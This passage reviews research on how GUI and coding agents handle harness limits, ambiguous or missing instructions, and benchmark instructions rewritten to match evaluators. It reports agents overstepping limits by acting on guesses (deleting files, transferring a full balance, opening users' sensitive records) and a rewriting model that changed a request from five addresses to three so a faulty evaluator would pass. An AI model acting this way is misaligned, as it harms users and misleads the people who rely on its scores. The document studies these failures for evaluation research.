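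This limitation persists in newer systems. The test framework that Bardet and colleagues published in November 2026 handles only clicking and filling in fields, and would need a new specialised agent for each additional action type. Li and colleagues excluded MiniWoB++'s date- and time-entry tasks because their text-based interface couldn't operate the controls properly. In ComponentBench, agents using Browser-Use completed 29.7% of drag-and-drop and similar tasks, while agents using screenshots and coordinates completed 57.4%. Browser-Use did better on most other types of control, but Guan and colleagues found that its actions could not reproduce a real drag on tasks such as moving cards between columns.

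A harness may offer the right action but execute it badly. Shao and colleagues collected 335 failures in 40 open-source agent applications, excluding bug reports that attributed the problem to an ambiguous prompt. In one application, the scrolling tool scrolled 500 pixels when the agent requested 200. In another, taking a screenshot closed a dropdown list before the agent could choose an option, so the agent kept reopening it. No description of the desired option would have helped. A third application typed a message before activating the chat box. Adding "click the chat box before typing" to the instruction might have worked around that fault.

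Agents can also fail because they don't control an input precisely enough. In one ComponentBench task, the agent had to drag a meter to 42% on a scale about 100 pixels wide. It chose the correct meter and understood the target, but had reached only about 28% when it ran out of steps. Rewording the instruction would help only if the page offered another way to enter the number.

Wang and colleagues had a similar problem with links inside paragraphs. The list of screen elements gave the boundaries of the whole paragraph, so a click at its centre missed the link. The team used image processing to locate the coloured link text and replaced the paragraph's boundaries with those of the link. Telling the agent to click the coloured words would not have worked, because the harness's click function accepts an element's identifier and not coordinates.

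## Ambiguous and missing information in a task

Someone who knows the application can usually fill in what a condensed test step leaves out. Other instructions lack information that even that person couldn't supply. If a user asks an agent to send the report to Sam, and there are two reports and two Sams, the agent can't work out which ones the user meant just from knowing the email program. It can then infer the answer from other evidence, adopt a default, guess, ask the user or stop.

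### When inference is legitimate

Users often expect the agent to infer missing details from the screen. About 13% of the instructions in *ElderBench* (2026), a benchmark of phone requests from older adults, refer to something on the screen without identifying it, as in "Screenshot this page" and "Add this number to the blacklist". The screen usually makes clear which page or number the user means, so asking would only annoy them. But if the screen shows two phone numbers, an agent that picks one is guessing.

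Defaults are harder to judge. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines et al., 2025) describes a task in which a user wanted to share notes with someone they knew only slightly. The sharing form defaulted to "Full Access", and the agent left it unchanged. The default was visible on the screen, but the software's designers had chosen it for everyone, and the instruction suggested that this user would want something more restrictive.

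An agent's inference can also be correct but still unauthorised. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to return a purchase and supplies only the item, the date and the reason. If the return form requires another detail, such as an order number, the agent may be able to find it in the user's account, alongside payment details. *GapLeak* counts the account as an unauthorised source because the user didn't provide it for the task. This is rather strict, since many people would expect an agent to look up an order number, though far fewer would expect it to send the shop their relatives' contact details.

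An inference is legitimate when the evidence leaves one reasonable answer and the user would accept the agent consulting that evidence and deciding for itself. The consequences of a mistake matter too. A wrong screenshot is easy to delete, but a payment to the wrong person may be impossible to recover.

When these conditions don't hold, the agent should ask or stop. In one example from *Fara-1.5* (2026), an agent filled in a feedback form with the ratings it had, then reached a required question about how a colleague could improve. It asked the user what to write instead of inventing a comment. Stopping makes sense when nobody can answer or the task is impossible. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) found that some newer models recognise impossible tasks fairly quickly, while others keep trying for longer.

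### Failures collected from users and tests

Users have reported that GUI agents guess badly when information is missing. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 users of GUI agents and analysed 221 Reddit posts for *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing*. Among the failures they describe, an agent ordered too much when the user hadn't specified the quantity or type of a product, and an agent without the user's address typed "example" into the address field. One interviewee pointed out that a person ordering milk tea can't be expected to know every available option, or what the shop calls it. Users may therefore be unable to write a complete instruction in advance.

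Other failures came from agents misreading words that most people would find clear. One agent took "spreadsheet" to mean a survey and produced a questionnaire. Another read the brand name Yidiandian literally, as "a little bit", and a third repeatedly misunderstood the word "first" even after the user tried more specific prompts. More specific wording sometimes helped. One agent could not understand an instruction to open a VPN, but it could follow one that named the program and the control to click.

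The reports can't show how often vague wording causes failure. Zhang, Chen and colleagues searched Reddit for terms including "mistake" and "fault" and kept posts about things that had gone wrong, so equally vague requests that succeeded would not appear. After a failure, it is also easy to think of something the instruction should have included.

Shayegani and colleagues studied similar behaviour under controlled conditions. They define "blind goal-directedness" as an agent's tendency to pursue a goal whether or not it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. Their benchmark, BLIND-ACT, runs on OSWorld's desktop and has 90 tasks, 30 of which are ambiguous or lack details.

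In one task, the instruction asks the agent to run a script that tidies the current directory, but there are two scripts. Agents often chose one by its name without reading it, which deleted all the files. They could have resolved the ambiguity by reading both scripts. In another task, the instruction for a bank transfer omitted the amount and the account, which only the user could have supplied, and the agent transferred the checking account's whole $2,350 balance.

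A language model judged whether each agent showed an intention to act on an unsupported assumption, and whether it carried that intention out. Averaged over nine models, agents showed the intention in 74.0% of the 30 ambiguous tasks and carried it out in 42.6%. Some models failed to carry it out mainly because they lacked the ability. Llama-3.2-11B showed the intention in 76.6% of tasks but carried it out in only 16.6%, while Claude Opus 4 showed it in 56.7% and carried it out in 46.7%.

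A prompt that asked the agents to consider safety and context and to reflect before each action reduced the averages to 58.9% and 29.2%. Claude Opus 4 improved a great deal, to 20.0% and 16.7%. With the prompt, GPT-5 showed the intention less often but carried it out in 53.3% of tasks, up from 50.0%.

Another 30 tasks leave out context that the agent can find on the computer. In one, a user asks the agent to share agenda notes with colleagues, but the document also contains private notes. Agents showed blind goal-directedness in 81.1% of these tasks and carried it out in 52.5%. Many of the tasks involve threats or other harmful material, though, so the figures measure more than under-specification.

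These rates don't predict what happens with ordinary vague requests, because Shayegani and colleagues tested tasks on several agents and kept only those that reliably produced the behaviour. Most of the agents also had no way to ask a question. The standard OSWorld prompt allowed them to reply only with code or with one of three special codes for waiting, failing and finishing, and discouraged them from giving up. The prompt for OpenAI's Computer-Use-Preview model stated that the user would not be watching and did not want requests for confirmation. The study also had no clear versions of the ambiguous tasks for comparison, so it can't show how many of the failures the ambiguity caused.

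### The same form with and without a missing value

Testing how agents handle missing information requires running the same task with the information and without it. Cheong and colleagues did this with web forms. They gave agents a summary of the user's details, and in one version the summary lacked a value that the form required. The agents could still open the user's other records. In both versions, the website's help text encouraged agents to provide additional information.

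The summary for a job application task omitted the email address. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro each invented a plausible address in all ten runs, and every submission failed. When the summary included the address and nothing else changed, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded every time, which is strong evidence that the missing address caused the failures.

In other tasks, agents searched for the value instead. On a medical form, GPT-5.4 opened an average of 16.7% of the user's sensitive sources when the summary was complete and 58.3% when it was incomplete. Cheong and colleagues suggest that an email address is easier to invent than an insurance number because its format is predictable.

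In travel booking, by contrast, several agents were less careful when they had all the information. When a value was missing, they did the minimum and left optional fields blank, but when given a complete summary, they opened more sensitive sources and filled those fields with payment details and other people's contact information. Cheong and colleagues think the help text had more influence when the agents no longer had to work out a missing value.

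### Goals, context and constraints in AM-Bench

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, made matched comparisons on a much larger scale, though with agents that work through files and software tools instead of a graphical interface. They adapted 48 tasks from two existing benchmarks, including sales reports, form filling and meeting scheduling. Each task has a fully specified version and six others, in which one kind of information is either ambiguous or missing:

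- The goal is the result the user wants, including what the agent must deliver.
- The context covers the files, sources and tools needed to produce it.
- The constraints are the limits on what the agent may do or open.

In one task, the full instruction is to count the lines in a file and submit the count as a single whole number. In the version with an ambiguous goal, the instruction is only to provide a suitable summary of the file, which could also mean a paragraph about its contents. The version with a missing goal includes the file's location and some restrictions, but no indication of what to produce.

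The evaluator scores completion and compliance separately, and success requires both. Completion means the agent produced the required result and took the required steps. Compliance means it broke none of the constraints. The evaluator applies the full version's requirements to all seven versions, including those the agent never received.

Huang and colleagues tested five models (two from DeepSeek, two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, and GLM-5.3) in each of four harnesses. With three runs per version, this came to 20,160 runs. The last column of the table gives the share of runs in which the agent asked for information or permission.

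| Version | Completion | Compliance | Success | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully specified | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

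Completion rates for unclear goals are low partly because runs were scored on whether the agent completed the intended task, not on whether it behaved sensibly. For example, a good paragraph about the file would fail because the hidden requirement was a line count. An agent that asked a question received no answer, so its run usually counted as incomplete even if asking was the best choice.

Ambiguous context also raised average use from about 107,000 tokens (the units of text that models process) to 181,000. Huang and colleagues suggest that agents used some of the extra tokens to find and compare possible sources.

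Agents whose instructions left out constraints finished as many tasks as agents with full instructions, but every completed run broke a rule. Measuring only completion would have hidden this. However, some of these instructions did more than leave out a rule. In the meeting-scheduling task, Huang and colleagues removed both the ban on opening protected material and the warnings in the tools' descriptions, and added an instruction to use any validation material that seemed useful. An agent that opened the protected material was doing what the added instruction suggested. The 0% success rate is therefore partly due to misleading instructions, and omission alone might have lowered it less.

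Under-specification also reduced reliability. With full instructions, agents succeeded in at least one of three runs in 85.0% of cases and in all three in 67.0%, where a case is one task with one model and harness. With an ambiguous goal, the figures fell to 39.7% and 10.8%, so in most of the cases where an agent succeeded at least once, it also failed at least once.

Agents asked for information most often when the goal was missing, but even then in fewer than a third of runs. They sometimes left the task unfinished without asking. GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness broke no rules but did not complete the task in 112 of 141 runs with a missing goal, and it asked for information in only 55 of those 112.

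Agents asked for clarification least often when the constraints were unclear, probably because an agent can continue without knowing a constraint but needs a goal to know what to do.

Since nobody answered the questions, Huang and colleagues estimated what answers might have achieved. For each run, they calculated

(1 − C) × J + C × F

where C is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't, J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and F is the average success of the same model and harness on the fully specified task. In effect, a run that asked receives the score it would probably have had with full instructions. Estimated success rose from 12.5% to 36.6% for missing goals, but only from 0% to 3.2% for missing constraints. These estimates are probably optimistic, because they assume complete answers and ignore any rules the agent broke before asking.

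How often agents asked questions depended heavily on the harness. Averaged over the six under-specified versions, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in a harness called NullClaw and in 8.5–10.7% of runs in the other three. Performance on clear tasks was also a poor guide to performance on unclear ones. The two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success rates with full instructions and the lowest across the under-specified versions.

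### Wrong targets and excessive scope

AM-Bench changed both tool descriptions and instructions. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changed only the instructions, which makes their effect easier to isolate. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, tests coding agents, which run commands and edit files, on 69 families of tasks from DevOps (building, releasing and running software). Each family involves one operation, such as deleting a temporary branch of code or restarting a service.

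For each family, Ji and colleagues wrote one fully explicit instruction by hand. They then produced 31 variants by filling slots with different wording, so these are templated instructions of a kind. The variants differ along three axes:

- Intent clarity has four levels, from an explicit action to a vague indication of what the user wants.
- Target certainty also has four levels, from a unique name to a phrase such as "the old one" that fits several objects.
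- Blast radius, meaning how far the damage from a mistake could spread, has two levels. The operation affects either a contained development system or a shared one, where a mistake could be irreversible.

The evaluator compares the system before and after each run and can record two kinds of error, sometimes for the same action. It records a wrong target if the agent acted on an object the user didn't mean, for example by deleting a different branch. It records excessive scope if the agent did more than the task required, for example by deleting the right branch with a command that also removes others.

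The table shows results for runs in which the agent acted, pooled over five combinations of model and harness. Each cell compares the clearest or safest level of an axis with its vaguest or most dangerous level.

| Axis | Correct action only | Wrong target | Excessive scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target certainty | 67.9% → 8.6% | 9.6% → 75.1% | 31.4% → 87.0% |
| Intent clarity | 50.9% → 29.4% | 31.9% → 50.4% | 47.3% → 66.3% |
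| Blast radius | 42.4% → 43.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% | 54.9% → 54.3% |

A vague target did by far the most harm. When the target was clear, an agent could often work out a vaguely worded action, but knowing the action didn't help it choose among several objects. The effect remains after adding back the runs in which agents took no action. Agents acted in 70.9% of runs with the clearest targets and 59.5% with the vaguest, and the share of all runs in which they took only the correct action fell from about 48% to 5%.

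The headline rate covers only the runs in which agents acted. Depending on the model and harness, agents chose a wrong target or exceeded the scope in 55.8–67.8% of those runs, and in 27.0–46.3% of all runs.

Agents asked more often as the target became less certain, but the potential damage hardly affected their behavior. They acted in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared ones. Ji and colleagues point out that when the target is missing, the agent can see the candidates and ask which one the user means, whereas a dangerous setting doesn't suggest such an obvious question.

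As in AM-Bench, how often agents asked depended on the model and the harness. DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7% of runs. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex harness but 10.5% in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that the Codex harness makes asking a more obvious option.

### What may carry over to GUI agents

The need to choose among similar objects carries over most directly from coding agents to GUI agents. A GUI agent that sees three files called "report" has the same problem as a coding agent with three old branches, and BLIND-ACT's two scripts are a graphical example of it. GUI agents can also act too broadly, such as by selecting every message in a folder or leaving a document open to everyone. They will probably rarely ask about rules that nobody has mentioned, since a missing rule doesn't stop an agent from clicking or running a command.

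The rates probably don't carry over to GUI agents. A single command can delete hundreds of files without warning, whereas a graphical interface often shows the selected items and requests confirmation. Ji and colleagues also switched off the confirmations that coding agents can request before acting. GUI agents also sometimes click the wrong object even when the instruction names the right one, so naming the target more clearly would prevent a smaller share of their mistakes than of coding agents' mistakes.

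There is less direct evidence from graphical interfaces, but it supports the same conclusion. In *AmbiBench* (2026), phone agents that could not ask questions guessed some requirements of ambiguous tasks but completed none of the tasks. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues provide a closer test by comparing original and clarified versions of the same OSWorld desktop tasks.

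## Rewriting a task to state what success requires

In April 2026, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested whether clearer instructions make GUI agents more reliable. They used a language model to rewrite the instructions for 361 OSWorld tasks, adding any requirements that the evaluator checked but the original instruction omitted, then ran agents on both versions. Success rates rose for all three agent models. But the rewriting model had access to the evaluators' criteria, and some of its rewrites changed the request instead of clarifying it.

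### The rewriting procedure

GPT-5 wrote the new instructions. For each task, it received the original instruction, a screenshot of the starting state, the task's configuration file and the evaluator's code. It was prompted to identify what the evaluator checked that the instruction did not make clear, then rewrite the instruction with as few changes as possible. The new text had to sound like a person talking and keep essential details such as links. It could add only details that the evaluator checked, including exact file names, formats and locations, and it could not give step-by-step directions.

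The team then looked for rewrites that had gone wrong. They ran GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 three times each on the original and rewritten versions of every task. A language-model judge with access to the evaluator's code compared the runs and gave each task one label, such as genuine improvement, random variation, or a fault like making the task impossible or giving away the solution. If the success rate had changed greatly, for example from every run succeeding to none, a person reviewed the task and edited the instruction if necessary. Reviewers corrected 25 of the 361 instructions, 20 because the rewrite had made the task impossible and 5 because it had made the task trivial.

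The main comparison covered GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, with three runs of each version of each task. GPT-5 ran in the Agent S3 harness and the other two used OSWorld's own scripts, so differences between models partly reflect their harnesses. Each model used the same harness for both versions.

### Results and paired tests

In the table, Pass^1 is the ordinary success rate and Pass^3 is the share of tasks completed in all three runs. The last two columns are for two statistical tests, and an asterisk marks a result that would arise less than 5% of the time if rewriting had no effect.

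| Model | Pass^1 | Pass^3 | Net gain in reliable tasks | Change in successes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.576 → 0.681 | 0.454 → 0.576 | 48* | 0.327* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.702 → 0.731 | 0.612 → 0.673 | 22* | 0.089 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.508 → 0.555 | 0.357 → 0.382 | 9 | 0.141* |

Both tests compare each task with itself, which prevents differences in difficulty between tasks from obscuring the effect. McNemar's test counts a task as reliable if all three runs succeeded. If b tasks became reliable after rewriting and c tasks stopped being reliable, the test statistic is

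(b − c)² / (b + c)

A net gain of 9 is therefore strong evidence if only 9 tasks changed status, and weak evidence if 100 did.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also takes partial improvements into account. It uses the change in each task's number of successes, leaves out tasks with no change, and ranks the rest by the size of the change. It then adds up the ranks of the tasks that improved.

Suppose four tasks go from 0 successes to 3, from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 to 2. McNemar's test counts two tasks that became reliable and one that stopped being reliable, and leaves out the task that went from 1 to 2. The Wilcoxon test ranks the changes by size, so the three changes of one success share rank 2 and the change of three successes has rank 4. The ranks of the improvements add up to 8 out of 10.

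GPT-5's improvement was significant under both McNemar's and Wilcoxon's tests, Claude's only under McNemar's, and Kimi's only under Wilcoxon's. This reflects a real difference in how the models improved. The gap between Pass^1 and Pass^3 narrowed from 0.090 to 0.058 for Claude and from 0.122 to 0.105 for GPT-5, but widened from 0.151 to 0.173 for Kimi. Rewriting helped Kimi succeed more often without making it more consistent. Even for Claude, about 64% of the gap remained, so unclear instructions explain only part of the unreliability.

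Some tasks also got worse. By the formula above, Kimi's net gain of 9 tasks can miss significance only if at least 16 tasks became reliable and at least 7 stopped being reliable. Some of those 7 may have changed by chance. GPT-5's results also contain a small discrepancy, because a rise of 0.122 in Pass^3 corresponds to about 44 of the 361 tasks, not 48.

In another of the study's experiments, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues changed the desktop's wallpaper, cursor size, dock position, icons and time zone, none of which affected how the tasks worked. Claude had a net loss of 20 reliable tasks, almost as many as the 22 it had gained from rewriting. GPT-5 had a net loss of 10, which was not significant and was much smaller than its gain from rewriting. When randomness was removed from text generation for three smaller models, OpenCUA and UI-TARS-1.5 gained about 20 reliable tasks each, while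 Qwen3-VL-8B lost 20.

### What one rewrite added

The spreadsheet example shows how much a "minimal" rewrite could contain. The original instruction asked the agent to add one entry for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, from Google Scholar, to an existing table called researchers.xlsx. GPT-5's version added these facts:

| Added fact | What it settles |
|---|---|
| The file is on the desktop, at a stated path | Where to find the table |
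| The entry is a single new row at the end | Where the entry goes |
| The address of LeCun's Google Scholar profile | Which page to use |
| The six columns, in order: name, citations, h-index, i10-index, most cited work and a PDF link to that work | What the entry contains |
| The citation count and the two indices, which also measure citations, use the "All" figures | Which of Google Scholar's figures to copy |
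| The most cited work is the first publication listed on the profile | How to identify the work |
| The link is the external PDF or full-text link on that publication's details page | Which link to copy, and where to find it |
| The agent must save the file | What to do at the end |

Success rose from 0% to 100% with the rewritten instruction. With the original, agents often failed to add a row, entered the wrong paper or link, or got stuck while browsing. The evaluator required an exact match, so one wrong cell would fail the task.

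Specifying "All" resolves an ambiguity, because Google Scholar shows figures for both a researcher's whole career and recent years. The rewrite also gives the column names, which an agent could have read in the spreadsheet. Providing the profile address removes a search from the task, along with the risk of meeting a CAPTCHA or login page. The rewrite also includes an instruction to open the publication and copy its link, which is a short procedure even though the prompt prohibited procedures.

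This example can't show which addition mattered most. Under exact matching, the agent may have needed several at once, so supplying all but one might have left success at 0%.

### Rewrites that changed the request

GPT-5 sometimes misread the evaluator. In one task, the user said that the picture on a slide was too dim and asked for a brighter copy. The function that checked the result had "brightness decrease" in its name, but it was set up to check that the original picture was darker than the new one. GPT-5 relied on the name and rewrote the request to say the picture was too bright and should be darker. An agent that followed this instruction correctly would always fail. A person restored the original meaning but kept some other additions, including a ban on cropping or resizing the picture.

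Another rewrite revealed the answer. The original task was to find community discussions and open the one with the most replies. GPT-5's version named that discussion and gave its web address, so the agent could open it without searching. The corrected version removes both, but it still names the website, FlightAware, and specifies that the topic must have the most replies on the entire site. The original included neither detail.

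In the most troubling example, a user in Shenzhen wanted the addresses of five self-service machines. The faulty evaluator split the document at every space or new line and failed any document that did not produce exactly three pieces. GPT-5 therefore changed the request from five addresses to three and prohibited titles, numbering and extra spaces. Successful runs rose from zero to three out of three.

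The published analysis describes this as a clear improvement in alignment with the evaluator and includes no corrected version. A user who asked for five addresses would not be satisfied with three, so the evaluator needed fixing, and rewriting the instruction hid its fault.

The review process was poorly suited to finding this kind of mistake. A rewrite that reverses a request lowers success if the evaluator is right, which prompts someone to investigate, but it can raise success and look like an improvement if the evaluator is wrong. The judge also had no specific label for a rewrite that raised the score by changing what the user wanted, although it had a rarely used category for other misinterpretations.

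### How far the gains generalise

The biggest limit on the results is that GPT-5 had access to the evaluator's code, which contains the marking criteria. These criteria represent what the user is supposed to want, so GPT-5 could resolve each ambiguity in the way that would pass. A model rewriting an ordinary request has no such code and may confidently choose the wrong meaning. The experiment therefore estimates the benefit of stating the requirements fully, which the person who wants the task done may be able to do. It doesn't show how much an agent would gain if a model rewrote the request without seeing the criteria.

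A useful control would have been for GPT-5 to rewrite the same tasks without seeing the evaluators. If success had risen about as much, better wording would explain most of the gain. If it had hardly changed, the gain would mainly come from the information in the evaluators.

The rewrites also made some tasks easier by removing work, as the LeCun example shows. To guard against this, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues forbade procedures in the prompt, used the judge to look for rewrites that gave away the solution, and had people restore the difficulty of five tasks. Disclosed answers are therefore unlikely to account for most of the gains. Smaller shortcuts could still get through, and the team did not count how many rewrites supplied information that the agent would otherwise have had to find.

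The correction process relied on large changes in the scores of two of the tested models, GPT-5 and Claude, so it was likely to catch rewrites that made a task impossible for either one but could miss rewrites that did slight harm. People corrected impossible instructions in 20 tasks, 5.5% of the total. If Claude completed all of these reliably after correction, leaving them uncorrected would have reduced its Pass^1 from 0.731 to about 0.676, below the original 0.702. The true effect was probably smaller, and the five trivial tasks would have offset some of it. Still, without human correction, rewriting might have lowered Claude's score.

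The team can reasonably reply that they could have learned nothing about ambiguity from impossible tasks, and that reviewers checked the runs and the evaluator's requirements before changing anything. Kimi's result also supports their case, because its success rate rose by 4.7 percentage points even though its scores played no part in choosing which rewrites to correct. GPT-5's larger gain of 10.5 points is harder to interpret. GPT-5 might be unusually good at following instructions it wrote itself, or missing requirements might have caused more of its original failures.

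### Repairing the instruction or the evaluator

When an instruction and an evaluator disagree, a benchmark's maintainers can change either one. The right choice depends on what a reasonable user would accept. Epoch AI describes an OSWorld task that asks for cars available from the 10th to the 11th of next month, while the evaluator also requires the start and end times to be noon. Changing the evaluator to accept any time would be better than adding "at noon" to the instruction, which would help agents pass but impose a restriction the user never mentioned.

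In another task, the instruction to "align" a text box could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it. Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether this was too ambiguous. The instruction needs a few more words unless both results are acceptable. The reviewers also noticed that people who knew the conventions for slides or code were less likely to find such tasks hopelessly ambiguous, so it is difficult to say how many OSWorld tasks need rewriting.

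When XLANG Lab revised the benchmark, it preferred to repair evaluators and adjusted instructions only when absolutely necessary, according to its *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). For example, one instruction asked for two spreadsheet files to be joined but did not say how to handle the header rows, so the maintainers accepted every valid way of joining the files. When they changed wording, they added file formats, exact paths, measurements, or limits such as using only a program's built-in features. Even so, the revision changed most instructions, and Epoch AI found that the maintainers had since updated about 10% of them.

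Some evaluators were still faulty after this revision. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures, including 57 from the revised OSWorld. In 8 of the 57, the agent had completed the task but the evaluator rejected its solution. Two others involved broken tasks, such as reading the battery level on a virtual machine with no battery information.

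If 14% of GPT-5's failures on the original instructions were also wrongly rejected solutions, its success rate should have been about 6 percentage points higher. The comparison is rough because the reviewed runs came from other agents, but it suggests that a fair part of GPT-5's gain could have come from telling it which of several good solutions the evaluator would accept.

*AndroidControl-Curated* (Leung, Xi and Zuo, 2025) separates these effects better, though it measures individual phone actions rather than repeated runs of whole tasks. Leung and colleagues first changed only the scoring, so that a click anywhere inside the correct screen element counted as correct. On the hard tasks, this raised the success rates of five models by 6.9 to 11.5 percentage points. They then corrected the tasks and their expected answers, which added another 3.1 to 6.2 points.

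Only about a third of the faults that Leung and colleagues report were unclear instructions, and more than half were wrong expected answers. Rewording the instructions therefore probably raised scores less than all the corrections combined. Even the combined gain may be overstated, because they looked for faults only among tasks that three agents had all failed, then included those agents in the test. Correcting only tasks that an agent has failed can hardly lower its score. A language model proposed the corrections, and people checked a large random sample of them.

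One of these corrections made the instruction clearer but also meant the agent no longer had to work out where to look. The original instruction asked for inspiration from a particular artist's literature artwork in the DeviantArt app. The new one directs the agent to the app's "Daily Deviations" section.

A stricter instruction can also make a task harder. Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence WebVoyager*, audited 643 tasks on 15 live websites and produced a revised set of 535. They made several kinds of change:

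| Original wording | Revised wording | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Find a recipe | Find it on a named website | Using another site now counts as failure |
| Book a highly rated hotel | Find a highly rated hotel | The agent no longer has to guess whether to make a reservation |
| Fixed dates in 2024 | Dates calculated from the day of the test | The task stays possible, with the dates always equally far ahead |
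| Open now | Open at 10:00 a.m. | The answer depends less on when the test runs |

Templates can make instructions less precise, but they can also make them more precise, for example by filling in the dates automatically. The revised hotel task still doesn't define "highly rated", however.

OpenAI's Operator agent completed 68.6% of the revised tasks, compared with the 87% OpenAI reported on the earlier benchmark. This 18-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of clarification, because Akkil and colleagues also removed easy tasks, added new ones and standardised the testing conditions. The better evidence for their revision is that human reviewers agreed on 95.9% of verdicts, since people should at least be able to agree on whether an agent completed a clear task.

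One general rule can sometimes replace many separate rewrites. *WebArena Verified* reviewed all 812 tasks in WebArena, which run on copies of websites, clarified ambiguous instructions and repaired evaluators. On the one baseline agent tested, the number of runs wrongly marked as failures fell by about 11%. ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* project page describes a standard answer format in which agents state whether they retrieved information, changed something or only navigated to a page. The evaluator treats "Jan" and "January" as the same month, so the instruction doesn't have to specify how to write it.

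The people who repair tasks may also have a stake in the score. In *Surfer 2* (2025), the agent's developers corrected 71 WebArena tasks, sometimes giving the task a more precise focus, and used their own evaluation method. These changes may all have been justified, but they make the result harder to compare with scores on the original tasks. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) is more transparent. Its reviewers leave the instructions unchanged, overturn a fail verdict only with evidence that the agent satisfied the task, and report both the original and corrected scores.

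Benchmark developers can deal with ambiguity before they publish any scores. OSWorld 2.0 checked that each task was solvable from the instruction and environment as written, revised tasks when reviewers disagreed, and removed those that remained ambiguous.

### Evidence from newer agents

Stronger models have appeared since the rewriting experiment. According to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results from August, Claude Fable 5 completed 86.0% of OSWorld tasks and the top system completed 90.2%. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on these models.

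Claude Fable 5 scores 86.0% on OSWorld, so rewriting the tasks could raise its success rate by at most 14 percentage points, and some of the remaining failures must come from broken tasks or faulty evaluators. Newer models may be better at inferring what users mean, or they may have learned OSWorld's expectations during training. The leaderboard scores fit both explanations. Claude Fable 5's score also comes from a single run, so it doesn't show how consistently the model would succeed.

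The nearest comparison on more recent agents comes from Terminal-Bench, whose tasks use a text command line instead of a graphical interface. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, found faults in 28 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks. In 57% of the faulty tasks, the instruction and the evaluator did not match. One task asked agents to improve a database query, but the evaluator also required the database file to remain byte-for-byte identical. The repaired instruction states this requirement.

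Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions of the benchmark. Their fitted trend predicts that an agent scoring 60% on the original would score about 64.5% on the repaired version. Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code harness scored over 7 points above the trend. The two weakest agents scored lower on the repaired version than on the original.

The largest gains came on tasks where the instruction and evaluator did not match, which fits the OSWorld results. But the repairs also included new software versions, higher memory and time limits, and changes to evaluators, so we can't attribute the overall gain to wording alone. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, which may explain why the weakest agents did not benefit. For example, an agent that can't improve the database query will fail even if the instruction describes the file clearly.

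## Rewriting a task as explicit steps

In the OSWorld rewrites, GPT-5 could state the goal more fully but could not give step-by-step directions. A writer can instead list the actions that should reach the goal. These steps can supply knowledge the agent lacks, such as which menu contains a setting, but they work only while the software matches what the writer expected.

### One task written both ways

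Suppose the original instruction is "Change the phone's language to Spanish". It could become either of these:

- A fuller goal: "Change the phone's language to Spanish (Mexico), but keep the region set to the United States."
- Explicit steps: "Open Settings. Tap General. Tap Language & Region. Tap Add Language. Tap Español (México)."

The fuller goal specifies which kind of Spanish the user wants and what should happen to the region, but the agent has to find the setting. The steps lead to the setting but don't mention the region. Software changes also affect the two versions differently.

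| Change | Agent with the fuller goal | Agent with only the steps |
|---|---|---|
| "Language & Region" moves further down the page | Looks for the setting as before | Can still find it by name, but would tap the wrong item if the step gave a screen position |
| "Language & Region" moves out of General | Looks for the setting as before | Opens General, finds nothing to tap, and has to search or stop |
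| A dialog offers a software update | Can see that the update isn't part of the request | Has no step for the dialog and may try to tap something behind it |
| A dialog offers to change the region to Mexico | Declines | Has to guess |

Giving the agent the goal along with the steps avoids some of these problems, because the agent can then judge whether a step still makes sense.

Sometimes the user wants a task done in a particular way, as in a software test. *Instruction Agent* (Li, Hultquist and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user whose Amazon login is saved only in Firefox, so that an order may succeed in Firefox and fail in any other browser. Explicit steps would specify the browser, which an ordinary statement of the goal would leave out.

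### Agents with and without step instructions

*GUI Testing Arena* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, December 2024) compared the two kinds of instruction, using models that are now old. A "test intention" described what to test, while "test steps" listed the actions. Zhao and colleagues made the steps by joining the recorded actions for each task, so the instruction in effect contained the right answers in order. A task counted as successful only if every action was correct.

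| Model | Success with test intention | Success with test steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.14% | 16.39% |
| Qwen2-VL | 11.73% | 19.80% |
| LLaVA | 3.28% | 6.81% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o could already interpret the intentions but struggled with the complexity of the interfaces. They think Qwen2-VL gained the most because it had been trained on interface data, so it could act on a clear description of the next action. Their explanation is plausible, but GPT-4o could show the same pattern if it had trouble with the answer format or with the numbers that identified screen elements. GPT-4o failed about 84% of tasks even when its instructions included the correct actions.

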